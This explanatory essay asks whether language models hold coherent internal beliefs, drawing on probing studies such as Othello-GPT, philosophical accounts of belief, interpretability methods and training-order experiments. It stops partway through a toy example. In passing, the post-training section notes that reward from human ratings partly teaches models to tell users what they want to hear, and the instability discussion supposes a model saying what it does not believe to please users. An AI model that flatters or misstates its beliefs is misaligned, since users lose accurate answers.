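# Whether trained neural networks hold coherent internal beliefs, and how training history shapes them

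## How a neural network is trained and what it means for it to represent something

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers. Training sets these numbers automatically, adjusting them to reduce the program's mistakes on examples. Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, learn from written text and answer questions in writing. People often say that such a model "believes" something. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the word refers to anything inside the network, and the disagreement is hardest to avoid when a model contradicts itself.

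Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 times whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro. The river is in India and the Salar, a salt flat, is in Argentina, so the answer is no, which the model gave 198 times. In 200 separate conversations, the researchers asked whether the Salar is south of the river. The answer should then be yes, but the model said no 126 times. In the published pair of answers, the model places both sites in the right countries each time. It answers the first question by comparing hemispheres, but in the second answer it drops that comparison and argues that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

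The model's answers alone fit two explanations of what it believed. It may have had a settled view of where the two places are, plus a habit of answering no to questions of this form. Or it may have had no settled view of which is further south, and each wording brought up different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, partly because they could read some of the bias from the model's internal numbers before it began to reason, but they do not claim to have established the cause.

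Contradictions this persistent are uncommon in the better models. Across 4,834 reversed pairs and 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, the share that met the strict criteria ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, found that a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, still answers inconsistently. They gave it 350 questions, each with four logical rewordings, and it got 98.9% of the original questions right but all five versions right in only 86.6% of cases. Some of that gap probably has little to do with belief. The worst category was stacked negation ("Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?"), and a reader can misread that question without doubting that cats are mammals.

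### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while the network is in use. The network is organized in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations, which change with the input.

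Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. Suppose a network has one weight, *w*, and predicts *w* times its input. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and *w* starts at 1, so the prediction is 2 and the squared-error loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. Gradient descent computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* changes. Here it is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, and the minus sign means that raising *w* lowers the loss. The procedure then moves *w* against the gradient by a small fraction of the gradient's size. With a fraction of 0.05, *w* becomes 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, the prediction rises to 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. Another step takes *w* to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3. Training a large network works the same way, but each step adjusts billions of weights at once and uses a new small set of examples.

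This toy model is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Its loss is bowl-shaped, and with enough varied examples the bowl has a single lowest point, which gradient descent reaches from any start if the steps are small enough. Stacking more such layers would add nothing to what the network can compute, because multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6. Extra layers become useful when a non-linear function is applied to the numbers between them, most simply one that replaces every negative number with zero.

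Non-linearity also changes how far the training examples determine a network's predictions for other inputs. Suppose the training examples pair input 0 with output 0 and input 2 with output 6. Only one straight line passes through both points, and it predicts 3 for an input of 1. A single non-linear unit that computes *v* × max(0, *wx* + *b*) has three weights to adjust.

| Setting of the unit | Output for 0 | Output for 2 | Output for 1 |
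|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 1, *b* = 0, *v* = 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| *w* = 3, *b* = −3, *v* = 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| *w* = −1, *b* = −1, *v* = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top two settings fit both examples perfectly but disagree about an input that neither example covers. The bottom one is wrong, and gradient descent cannot improve it. The bracket is negative for every example, so a small change to any weight leaves the output at zero, which makes the gradient zero too. Adding a third example would give us as many examples as weights, but it would not fix either problem. If the new example says that 1 should give 3, it rules out the middle row, but infinitely many settings still fit (*w* = 3, *v* = 1 works as well as *w* = 1, *v* = 3), and the bottom row is still stuck. Where training ends can therefore depend on where it began and on the route it took, which researchers call path dependence.

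### From a prompt to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through its layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "in" can include information from "New" and "Orleans". A small non-linear network then transforms each list separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's list at the last layer.

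That prediction is a score for every token the model could produce next. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores to probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the only candidates were "Louisiana", "Texas" and "banana", with scores of 5, 2 and −2, their probabilities would be about 95%, 5% and 0.1%. A program then draws a token, usually a likely one, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. Because the draw involves chance, 200 runs of the same question can split 126 to 74.

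In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model is given existing text and predicts the next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If the text is "New Orleans is in the state of" and the model gives "Louisiana" a probability of 0.95 and "Texas" 0.05, the loss is about 0.05 when the next token is "Louisiana" and about 3 when it is "Texas". The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so training on a document that puts New Orleans in Texas makes the model more likely to predict "Texas". If a pretrained model separates true statements from false ones, it does so because the separation helps to predict text.

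Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on example conversations and reward some answers over others. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rated higher. Herrmann and Levinstein note that this partly teaches a model to tell users what they want to hear. Developers also reward more recent models for answers that a program can check, mainly in mathematics and coding. Both kinds of reward change the weights, so both are part of the model's training history.

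A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation. The text so far, called the context, changes only the activations, so each new conversation starts from the same state. (Chatbots that seem to remember earlier chats usually have stored notes added to their context.) A model can therefore come to treat a claim as true in two ways. Training can change the weights, which affects every later conversation, or someone can assert the claim in the prompt, which affects only that conversation.

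### Carrying information and using it

Activations are numbers, so it takes an argument to show that some of them are about rivers or cities. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compared what neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers mean by a representation and found no single answer. In the loosest usage, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Stricter usages require the information to be relevant to the system's goals and in a format that later stages can process. For example, the signal leaving the eye contains enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process it much further before the object's identity is easy to extract. The strictest usage requires the state to affect what the system does.

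The loosest usage of "representation" is too broad for questions about belief. From here on, a representation is a pattern of activations that carries information about something and that the network can use. Finding out whether the network does use the pattern takes a further experiment. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also lists the condition that a state that represents something should be able to misrepresent it.

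The standard example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. The network started with random weights, and its training data included neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

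Memorisation is one possible explanation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes the general dispute as whether a model's behaviour rests partly on representations or comes entirely from memorisation and a kind of randomised table look-up. Li and colleagues tested for memorisation by removing from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree. The retrained network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on games that included that opening.

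To find out whether the activations contained the board, they used probes. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a network's activations, without changing the network. A linear probe multiplies each activation by its own weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. If three activations are 2, −1 and 4, and the probe's weights are 1, 3 and 0.5, the total is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. With a threshold of zero, the probe outputs yes. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. A high score on new examples shows only that the information is there in a simple format. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still distinguished past from present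 tense with 82.8% accuracy in one of these networks, against 82.9% in a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, a probe can accurately read the count from some final-layer states that have no effect on the model's answer. It also reports that some middle-layer states affect the answer even though a probe reads the count from them poorly.

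In Othello-GPT, linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty never got their error rates below 20%. A non-linear probe reached an error rate of 1.7%, compared with roughly 26% on an untrained copy of the network. But a non-linear probe is itself a small neural network, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the probe, rather than the model, worked out the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed that worry by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, so the network already held the information in a simple format.

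A recent reanalysis supports the relabelled result but undermines the original linear one. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how accurately one can guess the board from who placed each disc, ignoring every flip. This method gets 80% of squares right. The black-and-white linear probe gets only 74%, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network represents more than who placed each disc. The mine-or-yours probe, at 99%, closes 92% of the gap between the guess and a perfect score.

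None of this yet shows that the network uses the representation. To test this, Li and colleagues edited the activations partway through a computation until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The predictions had an average of 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a simpler method, adding the probe's direction to the activations. These results are among the strongest evidence that a network uses a representation. They also meet the condition about error, because after an edit the network represents a false board and its predicted moves follow that board.

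Nanda and colleagues found that the usual account of how OthelloGPT predicts legal moves is incomplete. In that account, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) repeats, the network first updates its board and then works out the legal moves from it. But from about the thirtieth move on, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board does, perhaps because nearly every empty square is legal late in the game and a shortcut is enough. Edits to the board still changed the predictions in those positions, so the network seems to have more than one way to reach an answer. The same may be true of the river and the salt flat, where a model could have a good representation of geography and also a simpler way to reach "no".

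To judge whether a network's internal states form a coherent set of beliefs, we have to look at the finished network. In Othello-GPT, that would mean checking whether the readings for all sixty-four squares describe a possible board and whether the predicted moves fit it. For Gemini, it means checking whether the state that puts India in the Northern Hemisphere affects the answer to the reversed question.

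How training history shapes a network's internal states is a separate question from whether those states are coherent, and answering it requires comparing networks. Li and colleagues also trained a copy of Othello-GPT on about 112,000 human championship games (four-fifths of a collection of about 140,000, with the rest held back for testing). That copy predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best non-linear probe had an error rate of 9.4% across board squares, compared with 1.7% for the network trained on random games. The two sets of games differ in both size and style of play, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered, and the order of the games was not deliberately varied for either network. Answering one question would not settle the other, because a network's representations could be perfectly consistent even if their content depended on the accidental order of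 its training data, and a hundred training runs could all produce the same contradiction.

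## What would make an internal state a belief

A researcher has to distinguish beliefs from other patterns inside a network before checking whether those beliefs cohere or whether the order of training changed them. Philosophers debated how to do this long before language models existed, and some argued that certain networks would have no internal states that count as beliefs.

### An argument that networks leave no room for beliefs

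Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then people have no beliefs. Connectionism is the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks, and folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people by what they believe and want. Eliminativism is the view that beliefs do not exist. On this view, beliefs are like phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. Chemists dropped it when a better theory did not need it. Ramsey and his colleagues took no view on whether human memory does work like such a network, and they expected some readers to treat the conditional as a reason to reject the network models instead.

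Ramsey and colleagues start from what people ordinarily assume about beliefs. Beliefs have content, they cause other beliefs and actions, and they are functionally discrete, which means that a person can gain or lose one while keeping the rest. They call this combination propositional modularity. In one of their examples, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and nothing else. In another, Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel where the butler claims to have spent the evening is closed for the season, and that the morning train the butler claims to have caught no longer runs. He infers that the butler is lying. Either fact would have been enough, but we normally assume that there is a true answer about which one he reasoned from.

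Older computer models of memory fit this picture. A semantic network gives each proposition its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete one node without touching the others, and can see which nodes a question activated. Ramsey and colleagues contrasted such models with a small neural network that stored a set of propositions across all its weights. Adding one more proposition changed the weights throughout. Because no weight or group of weights belonged to one proposition alone, Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no separable state in the network is the belief that *p*, and Clouseau's question would have no answer there. Today's language models, trained by gradient descent, also store information across shared weights, on a far larger scale.

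Some critics denied that everyday psychological talk commits us to any particular design of the mind. Bogdan, for example, argued that commonsense psychology is a practice of gathering, using and sharing information about other people. On that view, if Henry searches the bedroom for his keys and can't tell anyone where they are, he has forgotten, whatever happened in his brain. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* replies instead that connectionism may fail to support folk psychology without showing that it is false, just as quantum physics doesn't support our everyday list of medium-sized objects and yet tables and chairs exist. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* answers a related argument by Paul and Patricia Churchland with an example from genetics, where the failure to reduce classical genetics to molecular genetics is no reason to discard the classical theory.

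Ramsey and colleagues partly anticipated the point about tables. They agreed that a new theory can correct an old one and keep its objects, as Copernicus corrected Ptolemy about the planets. They admitted that it is a judgment call whether the new theory's objects differ too much from the old ones to count as the same things. The dispute therefore depends on how discrete a state must be to count as a belief in the ordinary sense.

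Researchers have since learned to locate and edit single facts in language models, which seems to answer the 1990 argument. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) describes the best-known case in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Meng and colleagues prompted the language model GPT-J with "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it answered "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the answer disappeared, and put back the original activations piece by piece to see which ones restored it. The last layer before the output mattered most, as expected, followed by a particular middle layer. Retraining that middle layer to produce "Rome" also changed related answers. When asked how to visit the tower, the model advised flying to Rome.

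This is some evidence of discreteness, but less than it seems. Ramsey and colleagues never denied that a network can acquire one proposition at a time, since their own network did. The editing work adds that changing a small part of a large network can be enough. It does not show that the edited weights hold only that fact, because the same weights may help to store many others. The edited fact also has gaps that a person who came to believe the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would not have. Chalmers reports that the prompt "Rome has a tower called" does not bring up the Eiffel Tower, and that editing methods treat "cheese" and "fromage" as quite separate.

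A better answer to the 1990 argument may come from activations. Philosophers distinguish a dispositional belief, which someone holds even when asleep, from an occurrent one, which is active at the moment. Chalmers suggests that a network's weights encode the dispositional kind and its activations the occurrent kind. The 1990 argument is about weights, so even if every stored proposition shares the same ones, the activations for a particular input could still contain separable states. In Othello-GPT, for example, researchers could edit the states for single squares one at a time. An experimenter could test the Clouseau case in a network the same way, by editing the state about the hotel, leaving the one about the train alone, and checking whether the network still produces the conclusion.

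### Three accounts of belief

How much a network's internal states matter to whether it has beliefs depends on what a belief is. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that to believe that *p* is to have an internal state that represents *p* and plays the right causal role in producing other thoughts and actions. On this view, the relevant evidence for a network is that a probe can read *p* from its activations and that editing what the probe reads changes the network's behaviour. A network that gave the right answer by looking up a stored string would not qualify as believing *p*, however reliable it was.

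Dispositionalists, such as Ruth Barcan Marcus, hold that someone believes *p* if they are disposed to behave as if *p*. On this view, the evidence for a model's belief comes from what it does across many situations, including ones that never mention the claim. A model that believes Paris is in France should say so when asked, and should also plan a rail trip from Lyon to Paris without a border crossing. When a person's dispositions are mixed, Eric Schwitzgebel calls this "in-between believing". Chalmers thinks the term may suit a model whose verdict depends on the wording of the prompt.

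Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its overall behaviour is complex and best explained by them. They attribute the two together. The system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. Dennett calls this method the intentional stance. We treat the system as an agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. We do this with a chess program when we expect it to move its queen because the queen is under attack. If the method keeps working across many positions, interpretationists think nothing more is needed for the program to really have the belief. The method is harder to apply to a language model because it is unclear what the model wants.

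David Lewis imagined trying to learn what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from complete knowledge of Karl as a physical system, whereas Davidson allowed the interpreter only behaviour. Lewis conceded that nobody could do this in real life, but Chalmers notes that the task is more realistic with a neural network, because researchers can read every weight and activation.

These accounts can disagree about the same model. Suppose Gemini's activations correctly place the Salar de Arizaro south of the Ajay River even when it denies this, and these activations affect its other answers about the two places. A representationalist could say that the model believes the truth and states the opposite. A dispositionalist would see a mixed case, since the model nearly always answers correctly with one wording of the question and usually answers incorrectly with the other. An interpretationist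 would look for a set of beliefs and goals that makes sense of both answers, and might find none.

### The case for minds in language models

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) split the question into whether language models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the case for representation is strong. They collected the conditions for it that philosophers have proposed and found evidence that language models meet each one.

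Goldstein and Levinstein cite Othello-GPT as evidence that internal states carry information and affect behaviour. Some theories require a representation to share the structure of what it represents, as a map does. For these, they cite an experiment with GPT-3, an early large language model. Researchers showed it grids of zeros containing a single 1 and asked for the direction of the 1. After examples that used only north and east, it could also answer correctly for south and west, and it still could when the researchers rotated all the directions. For theories that require orderly reasoning, they cite a small network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. With much more training, it developed a general method, placing the numbers on a circle and adding them as rotations.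 Other theories require a history of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training provides one, since it favours weights that reduce error much as evolution favours traits that help an animal survive.

The evidence comes from different networks, some of them tiny, and each result covers one narrow subject. Together, the results make it hard to argue that neural networks cannot represent anything. But they do not show that any single model meets all the conditions, or that it meets them for a particular claim about the world.

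Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. If this common objection is right, the detailed criteria for belief are irrelevant to such models. The best-known phrase for this kind of objection, "stochastic parrots", comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the objection confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Natural selection favoured humans for leaving descendants rather than for finding out the truth, but people do track the truth in some domains because it helped them survive and reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly point out that a model would be better at predicting the next word of a physics textbook if it had some grasp of physics.

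Othello-GPT came to represent the board by learning to predict moves. This shows that the reply is right that training a model to predict doesn't rule out belief, but not that any model has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a "live hypothesis" that models track truth, and they are open to finding that none does. The training goal still affects what a model is likely to represent. Where the truth differs from what people usually write, predicting text rewards the model for knowing what people write. "Paris is in France" can't show which of these a model represents, because it is both true and what everyone writes. Post-training complicates the objection because it can reward true answers directly, though imperfectly.

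A related objection is that text alone cannot connect a model to the things the text is about. Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a hyper-intelligent octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. They argue that when one islander invents a catapult and describes it, the octopus cannot understand what it is. Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure what the octopus could represent, but see no reason it couldn't form hypotheses about what produced the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They add that the objection has little force against models that also process images.

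Goldstein and Levinstein were much less confident about dispositions to act. One doubt was that a system that only produces text has too few ways to act. They answered that much human action now takes place in text, and they cited experiments with the Ultimatum Game. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other, the responder, can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. After playing the responder, GPT-3 made more generous offers as the proposer. Models that run software and carry out long tasks have since weakened this doubt considerably.

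The objection they consider potentially the most serious is instability. A small change in the wording of a question can change what a model says or does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal with one view of the world. They offer two possible replies and endorse neither. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that an instance playing chess wants to win and does not care about the poem another instance is writing. The other is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied answers, and the model sometimes says what it does not believe.

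Treating each conversation as a new agent removes the contradiction but makes attributing beliefs much less useful. Gemini gave both answers to the reversed river question under identical wording. If each conversation held a separate agent with its own beliefs, learning what one believed would tell us little about the next. Appealing to a hidden stable goal keeps the beliefs useful, but it requires evidence of belief that is independent of the answers, since otherwise any inconvenient answer could count as a lie. It also fits the river case badly, because a wrong answer about a salt flat seems unlikely to please any user. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that instability is a problem for representationalists too. A state that guides behaviour under one wording but not another is a doubtful candidate for a belief. But a representationalist can look inside the model for the missing evidence,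 so Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier to settle on that account.

### Four conditions, applied to one sentence

One common way to measure a person's beliefs is to offer them bets, but a model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a state that represents a sentence as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that the model then uses to generate text. They require such a state to meet four conditions, which they call accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

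Suppose that two probes read probabilities of truth from the activations of the same model. The numbers here are invented.

| Sentence given to the model | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Paris is not in France | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Proust was a French author | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Paris is in France and Proust was a French author | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Seven is larger than two | 0.55 | 0.96 |

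Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where we know the answer and expect the model to know it too. "Paris is in France" is an ideal test item, and both probes pass it. For readings that come in degrees, Herrmann and Levinstein ask for a strictly proper scoring rule, which grades probabilities in a way that gives a forecaster no reason to misreport. Under one such rule, the Brier score, a forecaster who announces probability *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false. Someone whose real credence is *p* therefore expects 1 − *p*(1 − *x*)² − (1 − *p*)*x*². The derivative with respect to *x* is 2(*p* − *x*), so the expected payment is highest when *x* equals *p*. Under this rule, Probe A's reading of 0.96 for "Paris is in France" scores 0.0016 below the maximum, while a reading of 0.6 would score 0.16 below it.

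Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because beliefs should help explain why models succeed, and true beliefs do that better than false ones. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but reasonableness is harder to test. They allow that it may be the better standard for a model trained on specially chosen or artificial text, whose beliefs could be badly wrong and still follow from everything it has read. Accuracy alone also doesn't show that a probe has learned to detect truth. In a list of settled facts, the true statements are also the ones that are "true and easy to check online" and "accepted by scientists", so the probe might have learned any of these properties.

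The two probes differ in coherence. Probe A gives "Paris is in France" and its negation readings that sum to 1.03, close to the 1 that probability theory requires. Probe B's readings sum to 1.88, so it isn't detecting truth. It might be responding to "Paris" and "France" appearing together. Published truth probes have failed on negation too. Herrmann and Levinstein also want the representation to be rich, which means that the same method of reading it should work on logical combinations of sentences. If the separate readings for Paris and Proust are 0.96 and 0.93, the reading for "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" must lie between 0.89 and 0.93, as Probe A's does. Probe B's reading for the combined sentence is also within its permitted range, so that test alone would not have revealed its fault. The reading should also stay nearly the same when the original sentence is reworded,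 for example as "France contains Paris."

A researcher can test coherence without knowing any of the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. But many things other than belief are roughly coherent, such as a representation of what most Westerners believe. It is also unclear whether models ought to obey the rules of probability, since those rules were developed for agents who act on their credences.

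Uniformity requires one way of reading truth to work across subjects. Probe A fails this condition because it works on statements about Paris and Proust but does little better than chance on statements about seven and two. The condition would also fail if truth pointed one way in the activations for geography and the opposite way for arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this condition is partly for researchers' convenience. A model that tracked the truth by different means in different subjects would in some sense have beliefs, but a researcher could not use results from "Paris is in France" to find out what the model believed about other subjects. Better tools could also reveal uniformity that simple probes miss. For instance, the truth of a compound sentence may become readable only at a later layer than the truth of its parts, and a method that allowed for this could still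 be uniform.

Nothing in the table tests use, which requires the model to rely on the state as one relies on a belief. A researcher could test this by pushing the state for "Paris is in France" towards false and asking the model whether the sentence is true. If it now answers "false", the state affects that answer, but a state that only controlled the choice between the words "true" and "false" would also pass this test. Stronger evidence would be the edited model telling a traveller to expect a border crossing between Lyon and Paris. Herrmann and Levinstein give a similar example, in which a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain, and the experimenter changes the state for "umbrellas keep people dry" to false. If the model then picks the newspaper, it was using that claim to choose.

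Whether a model uses an internal state as a belief is the hardest condition to test thoroughly, because what someone does with a belief depends on what they want. A model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write opposite things. Use is easier to test for grammar. If an edit to the model's internal state changes "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is", whatever else the model is doing.

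All four conditions come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold for meeting them. The better a state satisfies the conditions, the more useful it is to call it a belief. If no state in a model satisfies them well, they would stop using the word for that model. They apply the same graded standard to people, whose beliefs are not perfectly coherent either. So a claim such as "the model believes that Paris is in France" can be well supported in some respects and poorly in others. For example, Probe A might have found a belief-like state about geography in a model with no general representation of truth.

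The conditions apply to a model at one time, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how its beliefs should change. The standard ideal for people is conditionalization, which says that after learning *E*, your new credence in any claim should equal your old credence in that claim given *E*. Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to apply any such requirement to training, when the weights are changing, but they think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein connect this distinction between training and conversation to an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that a state is a belief only if strong evidence against it could change it. A model's weights cannot change while it is in use, so on her view nothing stored in them seems to qualify as a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model's activations respond to evidence in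 the prompt, which could give it occurrent beliefs even if it had no dispositional ones.

### Reading propositions from a network

Chalmers wants to go beyond finding one representation of truth and explain a network by its propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. He calls this propositional interpretability. Much existing work identifies concepts, which he argues is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the full proposition is not enough either, because a model that expects a war is very different from one that aims to start one. His long-term goal is a "thought log" that records these attitudes as they arise. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win,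 and then the goal of making that move.

Chalmers proposes a broader category of "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind, to avoid arguments about whether machines have minds. A thermostat has one such attitude when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees, and another when it aims at 70. But a thermostat's state would do poorly on Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions because it is neither rich nor uniform. Finding a generalized attitude in a language model is therefore a much smaller discovery than finding a belief in their sense.

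Of the four methods Chalmers weighs, the fact-locating technique behind the Eiffel Tower edit has to be run separately for every fact. Probes usually need a separate classifier for each proposition, and training them requires knowing which propositions are true, which is easy for a board game but hard for most other subjects. Written chains of reasoning are already in sentences, but they leave things out and can misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

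The remaining method, the sparse autoencoder, needs no list of propositions in advance. It is a second network that learns to re-express a model's activations using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. The largest one Anthropic applied to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 had 34 million units, with around 100 active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to have a meaning that could be put into words, though Claude did much of the interpreting. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning that unit up made Claude talk about the bridge constantly. Units like this mostly stand for concepts rather than propositions. If the units for "Australia" and "hot" are both active, we don't know whether the model represents Australia as hot.

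In an experiment by Feng and colleagues, a model that reads "Bob lives in Peru" and "Alice lives in Laos" appears to add one tag to its activations for "Bob" and "Peru" and another to those for "Alice" and "Laos". A probe that reads the names, countries and tags can recover who lives where. Chalmers regards this as a suggestive step towards reading whole propositions.

In an unfinished draft, *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, Tsvetkov objects that the tags show less than this. Putting the same label on two files doesn't merge them into one, and here the probe assembles the proposition outside the model. She makes the same objection to the Othello evidence. The network might encode a square's position and its colour separately and link them through learned rules of thumb. An edit could then change the network's moves even if it had no unified state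 for "the disc on this square is mine".

Tsvetkov's objection is strong against the claim that networks contain sentence-like propositions, but weaker against the claim that they contain something belief-like, because a belief may not need parts arranged like the words of a sentence. Tsvetkov assumes the standard philosophical view that a proposition is a structure built from concepts, while Chalmers allows map-like states to count as well. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions do not mention internal structure, so a set of tags could satisfy them if the readings were accurate and coherent and the model relied on the tags to answer questions about Bob.

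Her next challenge applies on either view. Networks often represent more features than they have neurons by letting the directions for different features overlap. One pattern of activations can therefore lie partly along the directions for several unrelated propositions and for different attitudes, such as believing and wanting. Sparse autoencoders help separate concepts, but they cannot show whether two concepts are active by coincidence or because the model has combined them.

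Tsvetkov also discusses a problem that Chalmers raises. Someone who believes *p* arguably believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so a complete thought log would never end. Chalmers suggests recording only active or important attitudes. Tsvetkov answers that inactive attitudes can matter a great deal, as when a stereotype stored in the weights skews a model's answers without becoming an active thought. She thinks the most promising solution is that networks, like people, do not draw most of the consequences of what they believe. She concludes that none of these problems rules out Chalmers's project, but that "there is no easy road" from a network's computations to its beliefs.

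The solution makes belief harder to test for. Tsvetkov cites an experiment in which researchers trained a network on random routes through Manhattan. The network gave correct directions, but the street map they reconstructed from its predictions contained streets running in impossible directions, so no possible city fitted all of its answers. If models commonly work this way, a researcher who has shown that a model represents *p* cannot assume that it also represents what follows from *p*, and has to test each consequence separately.

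## Two networks taught the same material in opposite orders

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained two copies of a small network that started with identical weights. One learned to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained for a long time on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence, until they were about equally accurate. After this shared training, the two networks still differed internally.

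Whether such differences last depends on path dependence, the extent to which a trained network depends on the route training took as well as on the final data and objective. When path dependence is strong, much of what a network learns early survives to the end, and small changes in the training procedure can produce noticeably different networks. One likely reason is that once a network gets the right answers by one method, its error is low, so the gradient gives it little push towards another. When path dependence is weak, later training overwrites early differences and every run arrives at much the same network. The modular-addition network in the previous section lost some of its early learning in this way when a general method replaced memorised answers.

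Agreement between runs and stability within a run are separate matters. For example, every run might go through the same late reorganisation. The finished networks would then agree closely, but we would learn little about them by checking halfway through training. The amount of path dependence may also vary with the architecture, the data and the training procedure, so there may be no single answer for all neural networks.

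### A network with one weight

A network with a single weight, *w*, shows how training history can have a permanent effect. Task A has the loss (*w* − 2)², which is lowest at *w* = 2. Task B has the loss (*w* + 2)², which is lowest at *w* = −2. In the last task, C, the network multiplies its input by *w* twice. The right answer for an input of 1 is 1, so the loss is (*w*² − 1)². Both *w* = 1 and *w* = −1 solve task C perfectly.

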